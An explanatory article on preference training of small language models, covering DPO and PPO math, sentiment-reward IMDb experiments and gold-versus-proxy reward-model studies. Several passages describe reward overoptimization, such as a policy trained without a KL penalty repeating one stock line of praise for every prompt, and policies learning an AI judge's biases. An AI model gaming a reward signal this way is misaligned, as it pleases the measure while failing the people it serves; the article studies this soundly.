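# Benchmarks and reward signals in preference-based alignment experiments with small language models

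## How preference training works, and why it is tried on small models

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and adjust the model to make responses like it more probable. The technique became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with ChatGPT in 2022, and it now exists in dozens of versions. Researchers usually try a new version on a small model first. They rarely pay people to judge the result, and instead use a sentiment classifier, a reward model, a larger language model acting as judge, or a short program. The significance of a gain on one of these stand-ins depends on what the stand-in measures and where the training labels came from.

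### From base model to preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and so to every possible response. Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which can continue a document but has no particular tendency to respond to a user. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of both terms, then stops.

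Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts by training it on example prompts with good responses, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Preference training then uses two copies of the SFT model. It updates one, called the policy, and keeps the other frozen as the reference model, from which the policy should not drift too far.

The next step is to collect preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In the classic method, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks the one they prefer, but many experiments build their pairs differently. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) used no human labels in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*. They took ordinary text as the chosen response and made the rejected one by cutting a sentence in half, shuffling the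 sentences or swapping in text from another example.

### The reward model and the KL penalty

To turn pairs into a number that training can raise, most methods borrow a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

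Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every reward changes no prediction. A reward of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not on the same scale.

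A reward model is usually the SFT model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

The policy $\pi$ then trains towards high reward, at a price for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

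$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. The second contains the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses, in nats. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model because the reward model was trained on responses similar to the reference model's, and its scores are unreliable for very different ones. Training the policy to maximize those unreliable scores can lead to overoptimization, where the measured reward keeps rising but the quality people care about does not.

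This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy weights each response by the reference model's probability for it multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective can be rearranged as a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are equal.

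Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one scores a point higher. The ideal policy makes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as probable as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta = 0.1$. The solution only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce, so preference training has few good responses to work with if the reference model is weak.

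Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because there are far too many possible responses to sum over. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead improves the policy by trial and error. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and subtracts the KL penalty. It then makes the better-than-expected responses more probable, clipping each update so that no single step moves the policy far.

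### Direct preference optimization

A shortcut appeared when Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the solution backwards. If the ideal policy follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)\, Z(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs only the pairs and the two models:

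$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The first fraction compares the chosen response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The bracket is the margin between them. The margin starts at zero because the policy starts out identical to the reference model. Training widens it, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Training uses no separate reward model and doesn't require the policy to generate responses. The loss depends only on the margin. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, the rejected one faster, and that it is not well understood where the lost probability goes.

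Lambert describes $\beta$ in DPO as setting the KL divergence explicitly, which is true of the ideal solution, but actual training stops short of that solution. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ also multiplies the size of each update, so a very small $\beta$ barely moves the policy. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence was 0.54 nats per token for $\beta = 0.01$ and peaked at 0.83 for $\beta = 0.002$. At still smaller values of $\beta$, the policy stayed close to the reference model. Adaptive optimizers, which most experiments use, hide part of the effect. Still, two experiments with the same $\beta$ may end at quite different KL divergences, so a comparison of methods is safer when it plots reward against measured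 KL.

### Four stand-ins for human judgment

The simplest reward signal is a sentiment classifier, which returns the probability that a text's tone is positive. It is fast and measures only tone. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) treated a public classifier of this kind as the true reward for continuations of film reviews.

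A reward model trained on helpfulness labels comes closer to what people want from an assistant. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. A reward model trained on this dataset estimates which response those labellers would have picked. Its scores can be used as the reward in PPO or to choose among sampled responses. In best-of-N sampling, Rafailov and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score.

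An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 to compare a model's responses with a baseline's, and reports the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's response. It also reports a length-corrected win rate, because AI judges tend to favour long responses. MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade a model's answers to 80 two-turn questions out of ten. The case for using a judge is that it agrees with people reasonably well. In one comparison of summaries by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 67% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 65% of the time.

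The fourth kind is a program that checks verifiable instructions, such as a word limit or a required format. IFEval is the usual benchmark. A pleasing tone or extra length doesn't inflate the program's result, but the program also doesn't measure the quality of the text. Of the four, only this program directly tests whether a response followed an instruction. Reward models and AI judges mix instruction-following with style, accuracy and many other qualities, and the sentiment classifier doesn't measure it at all.

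### The training signal and the evaluation score

Each stand-in can provide either the training signal, by labelling the pairs or scoring responses during training, or the evaluation score reported in the results table. Papers often use one word, "reward" or "preference", for both. The experiments below differ in how they separate the two. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

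| Experiment | Training signal | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, film reviews | Pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier | The sentiment classifier, plotted against KL |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | Human labels from Anthropic's dataset | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge |
| Lu and colleagues, chat | A filtered mix of public preference pairs | GPT-4's marks on MT-Bench, then AlpacaEval 2 |
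| Li, mathematics | Pairs built from the model's own attempts | A program that matches the final answer |

When the training signal and the evaluation score are the same, as with the film reviews, a gain shows only that the method optimises well. When they differ, a gain requires that the policy learned the signal and that the signal agrees with the score. A flat result could then mean that the method failed or that the labels rewarded something the score does not measure.

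The training signal and the evaluation are not always independent. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training now use labels from a strong language model, and GPT-4 is known to rate long text and text resembling its own more highly. If GPT-4 or a related model both labels the pairs and judges the results, a policy can learn to match the judge's biases without improving in any way a person would notice.

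An evaluation score can also become a signal without anyone training on it directly. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose about 100 loss functions, and gave it each one's MT-Bench score before it proposed the next. The loss with the best MT-Bench score (7.98, against 7.89 for DPO) did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where it beat the SFT model on 72% of prompts, compared with 79% for DPO. The reversal came to light only because they had kept AlpacaEval 2 out of the search.

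### What counts as small

In 2023 the standard small models were GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and Pythia, a family made for research. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-2-large, Pythia-2.8B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. By 2025 and 2026 researchers usually chose small models from current families, mostly with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) covers Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 2 billion, and *StoicLLM* (2026) uses Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, with at most 300 training examples.

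Researchers still use older models. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) works at GPT-2 scale, and Haque and colleagues went as small as a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The range extends up to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are still about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Parameter count doesn't fully describe a model, because most current families come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, usually labelled "Instruct". The Instruct version has already been through its developer's SFT and often through preference training too. An experiment that starts there skips the SFT stage and often adds its preference training on top of earlier preference training whose details are unknown. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO reaches a win rate of 18.2%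 from the base version of Llama 3 8B and 40.3% from the Instruct version. Li defends starting from Instruct models on the grounds that most practitioners do so and that it keeps the gap between base and Instruct out of the comparison. However, a final score alone is weak evidence of how much the new training contributed.

### Why experimenters choose small models

The first reason to experiment on small models is the low cost of training. Lu and colleagues report that one GPT-2 sentiment run takes about 30 minutes on four A100s, Nvidia data-centre chips, or two GPU-hours. Their sweep over nine values of $\beta$ therefore takes about 18 GPU-hours per loss function. Li's roughly 240 training runs used about 235 GPU-hours on the newer H100, or about $705 at $3 an hour. For DPO and its relatives, compute depended mainly on model size. A DPO run took four minutes at 0.5 billion parameters and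 about six hours at 7 billion, even though training the larger model updated only a small set of added weights. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) used one graphics card per run for models from 82 million to 8 billion parameters.

Olmo 3 Think 32B is an open model whose developers published details of their work. According to Lambert's summary, they tried four learning rates in the SFT stage alone, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to nearly 37,000 GPU-hours, more than 150 times as many as Li's whole study used.

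Small models take less compute to train, so researchers can repeat runs to check their results. Results can change with the random seed, which fixes such things as the order of the training data, and with the sampling of responses at evaluation. Lambert reports that when the Olmo 3 team evaluated the same finished models repeatedly, scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.88 points on IFEval and 1.24 on AlpacaEval, against 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A one-point lead on IFEval or AlpacaEval from a single run is therefore hard to distinguish from chance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares PPO with a related method across five seeds, and sweeps the settings of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Only a dense sweep reveals a pattern like Kruzhilov's hump-shaped curve for $\beta$.

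Some small models are also attractive for their openness. The *Pythia* (2023) suite offers public training data, the same data order at every size, and intermediate checkpoints that researchers can match to the exact text used in training up to that point. The newer Qwen, Llama and Gemma models have open weights, but their training data is not public, so an experimenter cannot rule out that it included the benchmark.

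Open weights let researchers inspect and change a model's internal activations, which they can't do through a commercial chat interface. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base version, one layer at a time, on 80 of Anthropic's preference pairs. Most of the shift towards the chosen responses came from a few middle layers, though the experiment covered only one pair of models and a small sample.

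Preference training can also fail for reasons specific to very small models. Haque and colleagues found that with a common low-precision number format, PPO's probability ratios could exceed a million in models under 200 million parameters. They also concluded that PPO helps only when the SFT model is already fluent and the reward model can distinguish good text from bad. A poor PPO result at that size may therefore be due more to numerical error or a weak starting point than to the method itself.

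Preference-training experiments on small models assume that the ranking of methods, though not their absolute scores, stays the same at larger sizes. If one method beats another at 1 billion parameters, it should also win at 70 or 400 billion. Large projects rely on a version of this assumption too. By Lambert's account, the Tülu 3 team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations at the 7-billion-parameter scale before settling on a final model. The formulas don't guarantee that the ranking will hold, because they describe the ideal policy and not how close a given model will get to it.

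## Experiments with a known reward: positive movie reviews

Measuring how close a method comes to the ideal policy requires knowing the reward exactly. Nobody knows the reward behind human preferences, so researchers often start with a task where the reward is defined as a sentiment classifier's score. A small model continues a film review from its opening words, and the classifier rates how positive the text is. The prompts come from a public collection of 50,000 IMDb film reviews, each labeled positive or negative.

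### How the DPO paper ran the task

Rafailov and colleagues went through five steps.

1. They trained GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on a subset of the IMDb reviews for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The resulting SFT model became the reference model.
2. They took 25,000 prompts, each the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review, and sampled four completions per prompt from the SFT model.
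3. They scored the completions with SiEBERT, a public sentiment classifier built on a model called RoBERTa-large. Four completions make six pairs, and the higher-scoring completion in each pair became the chosen one. This gave about 150,000 preference pairs without any human labelling.
4. They trained policies with several methods, varying how strongly each method held the policy to the reference model. DPO ran with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. There were 22 runs in all.
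5. After every 100 training steps they sampled from the policy on test prompts. They recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model, summed over the tokens of the completion.

They used these fairly large models because the default ones had produced low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards.

Each measurement gives one point on a plot of reward against KL. A point lies on the frontier if no other point has a higher reward at the same or a lower KL. A model that drifts further from the reference model usually gets more reward, so a table of final rewards would favour whichever method drifted most.

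DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL value. PPO was at a disadvantage because it trained against a reward model learned from the preference pairs, so Rafailov and colleagues also ran it with the classifier's own scores, using both a standard implementation and a version they had tuned themselves. DPO still outperformed both.

No policy can lie above the curve formed by the ideal policies. PPO with the true reward is trained to reach that curve, so if another method's results lie above PPO's, PPO must not have reached it. The cause could be a weakness of PPO or the settings and training length of this experiment, which tried only four KL targets.

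### Where the task came from

PPO had also fallen short in an older version of the task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews as a mock labeller to estimate how many human comparisons its method would need. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 added 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, and the reward was the classifier's log odds of positive sentiment. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

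Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible curve by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for the ideal policy. After 2 million training continuations, the length of their main experiments, PPO was still well below this curve. Longer training closed most of the gap. PPO's deficit in the DPO paper may also have been partly due to too little training.

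Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's scores matched people's judgments of sentiment. They trained another model on 5,000 comparisons by people who were told to reward "positive and happy" continuations. Labellers preferred its output to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of contexts. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews but scored passages from books, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result shows that a model can do well on a sentiment classifier and lose clearly when people judge the same quality.

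By 2022 the task had moved to film reviews. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) presented RL4LMs, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and a set of benchmark tasks. In the IMDb task, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 reads up to 64 tokens of a review and adds 48. A small classifier based on DistilBERT supplies the reward. As a check on fluency, the benchmark also reports perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to a GPT-2 model.

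| GPT-2 after | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| SFT on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

The policy trained without the penalty (last row) has by far the best sentiment score but wrote the worst text. It produced phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt, and 20% of the word pairs in its output were distinct, compared with 28% for PPO with the penalty.

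### What positive sentiment costs in KL

A small calculation shows how much drift the task really requires. Suppose half of the reference model's reviews are positive, which is close to GPT-2's average score of 0.489 in RL4LMs. Let the reward be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every positive review by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the negative ones alone, and rescales so that the total is one. The share of positive reviews is then

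$$p = \frac{e^{1/\beta}}{e^{1/\beta} + 1} = \sigma(1/\beta)$$

and the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, $p$ is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. The first term comes to 0.50 and the second to −0.17, which makes 0.33 nats.

| $\beta$ | Positive reviews | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

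A policy that always writes a positive review needs a KL divergence of only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model. It doubles the probability of every positive review, so the log ratio is $\ln 2$ for each of them. The reward can't exceed 1, so drifting further from the reference model doesn't increase it. A policy that answers every prompt with the same line of praise, which the reference model would write once in a million tries, also gets a reward of 1, but its KL is 13.8 nats.

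The KL divergence needed to always produce positive continuations also depends on the prompt. If only one in ten of the reference model's continuations is positive, that divergence is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. Even so, the DPO paper's KL targets of 3 to 12 nats allowed PPO a good deal of drift that would not increase a yes-or-no reward.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) reached this flat part of the curve in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. When they raised the number of training pairs from 7,500 to 10,000, the average probability of positive sentiment moved closer to its maximum of 1, and the KL grew about tenfold.

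Real classifiers return a graded score, so the reward keeps rising where the yes-or-no reward levels off. If the reward is the classifier's probability and the reference model's reviews are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal policy averages 0.90 at 1.3 nats of KL divergence and 0.99 at 3.6 nats. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 2.3 nats, nearly twice as much as going from 0.5 to 0.90. If the classifier gives most reviews scores near 0 or 1, the curve looks more like the yes-or-no case.

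Some experiments use the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as the reward. It has no upper limit, so a method can keep gaining reward long after practically every review is positive. Suppose the logits of the reference model's reviews follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The ideal policy then averages a logit of 4 at a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model, and a logit of 8 at 8 nats. The reward doubles, but a logit of 4 already corresponds to a 98.2% probability of being positive, and a logit of 8 to 99.97%.

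### Why numbers from different papers don't compare

Papers differ in several choices, including whether to use a probability or a logit. Three recent experiments add further variants. *PITA* (2025) presents a method that steers a model while it generates text. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjust a few internal activations without changing the model's weights. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a discrete flow model, which generates text by a different process from next-token prediction.

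| Experiment | Classifier | Reward | Check on drift or fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Trained on Amazon reviews | Log odds, no limit | KL per continuation |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | DistilBERT | Score from 0 to 1 | Perplexity |
| Rafailov and colleagues | SiEBERT | Probability, 0 to 1 | KL per completion |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | DistilBERT | 0 to 2 | KL from the SFT model |
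| *PITA* | DistilBERT | Logit, no limit | KL per token |
| Zhang and colleagues | SiEBERT | Positive minus negative probability, −1 to 1 | KL per token |
| *dFlowGRPO* | A sentiment classifier | Probability plus share of distinct words, 0 to 2 | Included in the reward |

A text that the classifier rates as equally likely to be positive or negative scores 0.5 in the DPO paper and 0 in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Two of the scales run from 0 to 2, but the same score means different things on each. In *dFlowGRPO*, the model scores 1.52 before reinforcement learning, when 60% of its texts have the right sentiment, and 1.99 at the end, when 99% do. Amini and colleagues add 1 to the score of any text the classifier labels positive, so no text can score between 0.5 and 1.5. On their scale, a review that scores 1.52 is one the classifier rates as barely positive.

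KL figures have a similar problem. The $\ln 2$ from the worked example is 0.69 nats for a whole review, but 0.014 nats per token if the review has 48 tokens. The KL of a whole text can only grow as the text gets longer, so the same model gives different KLs at different lengths. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), for example, evaluates one DPO-trained GPT-2 on continuations of 50 and of 256 tokens.

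Prompt length changes how hard the task is. After an opening of 2 to 8 tokens, the review can usually still turn out positive or negative, whereas a 64-token opening may already contain a complaint about the acting. In *PITA* the classifier scores the prompt and the completion together, so a negative prompt can lower the score, while in *dFlowGRPO* it scores only the 32 new tokens.

The fluency checks also catch different failures. The share of distinct words, used in *dFlowGRPO*, penalises a text that repeats itself. KL would penalise a model that gave the stock phrase from RL4LMs in response to every prompt, but the share of distinct words wouldn't, because no word occurs twice in that phrase. For these reasons, comparing rewards is informative only within one experiment, not between papers.

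### What a higher frontier is evidence of

Within one experiment, a higher frontier means that a method gains reward from its training signal with less drift. Knowing the true reward also lets researchers separate errors in the learned reward from errors in optimisation. They can run a method once with the true reward and once with a reward model learned from pairs, and the difference is the performance lost by learning the reward. Any gap between the true-reward run and the best possible curve comes from imperfect optimisation. For example, one baseline in *PITA* first learns a reward model from the pairs and does much worse than the new method. *PITA* attributes this to a poor reward model.

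The labels are much more consistent than human ones. In the DPO paper's version, a completion with a score of 0.9 always beats one with 0.8, just as it always beats one with 0.1. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) restores some uncertainty to the preference labels, in experiments with models of 125 million and 7 billion parameters. It converts SiEBERT's probabilities into log odds and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability of each preference. A completion at 0.9 is then preferred to one at 0.8 only 69% of the time, and to one at 0.1 about 99% of the time. The resulting label noise follows the formula that DPO assumes, which human errors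 may not.

A known reward also gives some methods information that they would rarely have elsewhere. Amini and colleagues (2024) modify DPO so that the required margin between two responses grows with the difference in their scores, which the classifier supplies here. With 5,000 and with 10,000 pairs, every point on the joint frontier came from the new method, and with 7,500 pairs 66% of the points did. Many human datasets, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge, record only which response won, so they lack the score differences that the method needs.

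Sentiment is also easy to learn. In RL4LMs, PPO reached 0.602 with a classifier trained on all the labels and 0.598 with one trained on a tenth of them, a difference well within the variation between random seeds. A method that performs poorly when the reward is hard to learn could therefore still score well on this task.

Most papers that use the IMDb task have a single scorer, which leaves out disagreement about what is good. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) invents two groups of labellers, a majority that cares only about brevity and a minority that gives sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. A method that learns a single average reward will mostly serve the majority. Because both groups' scores are known, the experiment can measure how badly the minority fares.

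The task's biggest limitation as a test for assistant training is that its prompts contain no instructions. The goal is the same for every prompt, so a policy can get full reward while ignoring the prompt, as PPO without a penalty nearly did. An assistant's response has to depend on the request, since a good response to one request is usually a bad response to another. A method that does well on this task would help with instruction-following only if there were a good reward for instruction-following to train on.

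### The charge that it is a toy

These limits have given the task a reputation as a toy, since it involves training an old model for one simple quality with perfect labels. Its defence is that it allows a measurement that more realistic tasks don't. Rafailov and colleagues say they included it because having the true reward let them compute the frontier. For summaries and dialogue they relied on GPT-4 as judge, so a poor result there could come from the method, the labels or the judge, whereas on the IMDb task the labels and judge are correct by definition.

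The defence is sound, but the best possible curve can be estimated only at modest KL. The estimate requires sampling from the reference model until it produces enough of the responses that are likely under the ideal policy. This takes very roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples per prompt, or two samples at 0.69 nats and about 160,000 at 12 nats. Ziegler and colleagues could not feasibly estimate the curve at the larger KLs that some of their policies reached. At those distances, readers can still use the plot to rank methods against each other, but not to judge how much room for improvement is left.

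The measured KL is also an estimate, and researchers now use this task to test how accurate it is. The usual method averages the log ratio over a sample of the policy's responses. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.5$, a positive review contributes 0.57 and a negative one −1.43, while the true KL is 0.33. The average over a small sample can easily be far off, or even negative, which the true KL can never be.

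Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, replace part of the sampling with an exact calculation. At each token of a sampled text, they compute the full KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up the results. Like the old estimate, the new one is right on average, and its variance is never higher. They also estimate the gradient of the KL penalty this way during training, and the resulting models appear on the frontier significantly more often. A difference between two published frontiers can therefore come partly from how the code estimates KL, even when both use the same reward and objective.

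Other researchers now use the task as a middle stage between simulation and human data. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) asked which pairs are worth labelling when labels are expensive. Their rule prioritises pairs whose labels would best help estimate the parameters that matter for the final policy. They began with simulations without a language model, where they could calculate each policy's exact shortfall from the ideal one. In one of these simulations, their rule reduced the shortfall by 4% to 44% compared with the best alternative they tested.

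They then repeated the DPO paper's IMDb set-up with GPT-2-large and a budget of only 175 labelled pairs. In one version, they generated eight completions for each of 175 prompts and used the rule to choose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. In the other, they generated two completions for each of 1,000 prompts and used the rule to choose which 175 prompts to label. In both versions, the rule gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than an arbitrary choice, even though the theory's assumptions hold only approximately for a real language model. The final stage used Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, which have no known true reward, so they relied on GPT-4.1 to pick the better response.

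## Experiments where a larger reward model stands in for people

Researchers replace the sentiment classifier with a large reward model trained on human preferences so that they can use the kind of prompts assistants receive and still know the reward. They treat this model's score, called the gold reward, as the truth. They then train smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies for it, much as an ordinary reward model trained on people's labels serves as a proxy for their judgment.

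### The gold-and-proxy design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models from the GPT-3 family. An SFT model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier work on training assistants with human comparisons. It scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one became the chosen response. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

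Next they optimised the policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored responses with the gold model along the way. The gold scores did not influence the optimisation. In a real project, human raters would have to do this scoring, and each point on a curve would need many labels because nearby points differ so little.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N doesn't train anything, but picking the top-scoring of N samples produces a new distribution over responses, which has a KL divergence from the reference model. To find it, rank every response the reference model might write by its proxy score, and let $u$ be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A response wins if the other $N-1$ samples all rank below it, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging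 the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 samples, 3.9 for the best of 128 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Beyond that, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. The formula doesn't depend on the proxy's quality, so choosing by random scores would give the same KL as choosing by excellent ones, provided each response keeps a fixed score.

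The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If the reference model has only two possible responses, equally likely, the true KL can't exceed 0.69 nats however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate that uses the selected response's own probability under the reference model. The correction matters mainly for short answers, which a model is likely to sample more than once.

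### The rise and fall of the gold reward

As optimisation pushed the proxy score up, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with two formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early gains, and $\beta$ controls how quickly they erode. This $\beta$ is fitted and is unrelated to the KL coefficient in PPO or DPO. Each formula has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

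In the best-of-N formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. In the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to its starting value at 7.4 times the KL of the peak. With made-up best-of-N values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.25 when the KL is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or roughly 200 billion samples, so best-of-N experiments can show only the start of a fall.

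"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formulas by trying several and keeping the best. The one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. However, the best-of-N formula, chosen using data up to N = 1,000, predicted new scores well up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats of KL divergence.

Optimizing against larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. The experiments yielded no clean formula for the effect of data.

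The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This suggests that findings from small policies may carry over to larger ones, although only two policy sizes were compared.

A KL penalty slowed PPO's drift from the initial model but didn't change the gold score at any given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping early. The paper notes that this result could depend on its settings, and its other PPO experiments used no penalty. PPO also needed a much larger KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

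### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain a fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is then noise and the other half is a real gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

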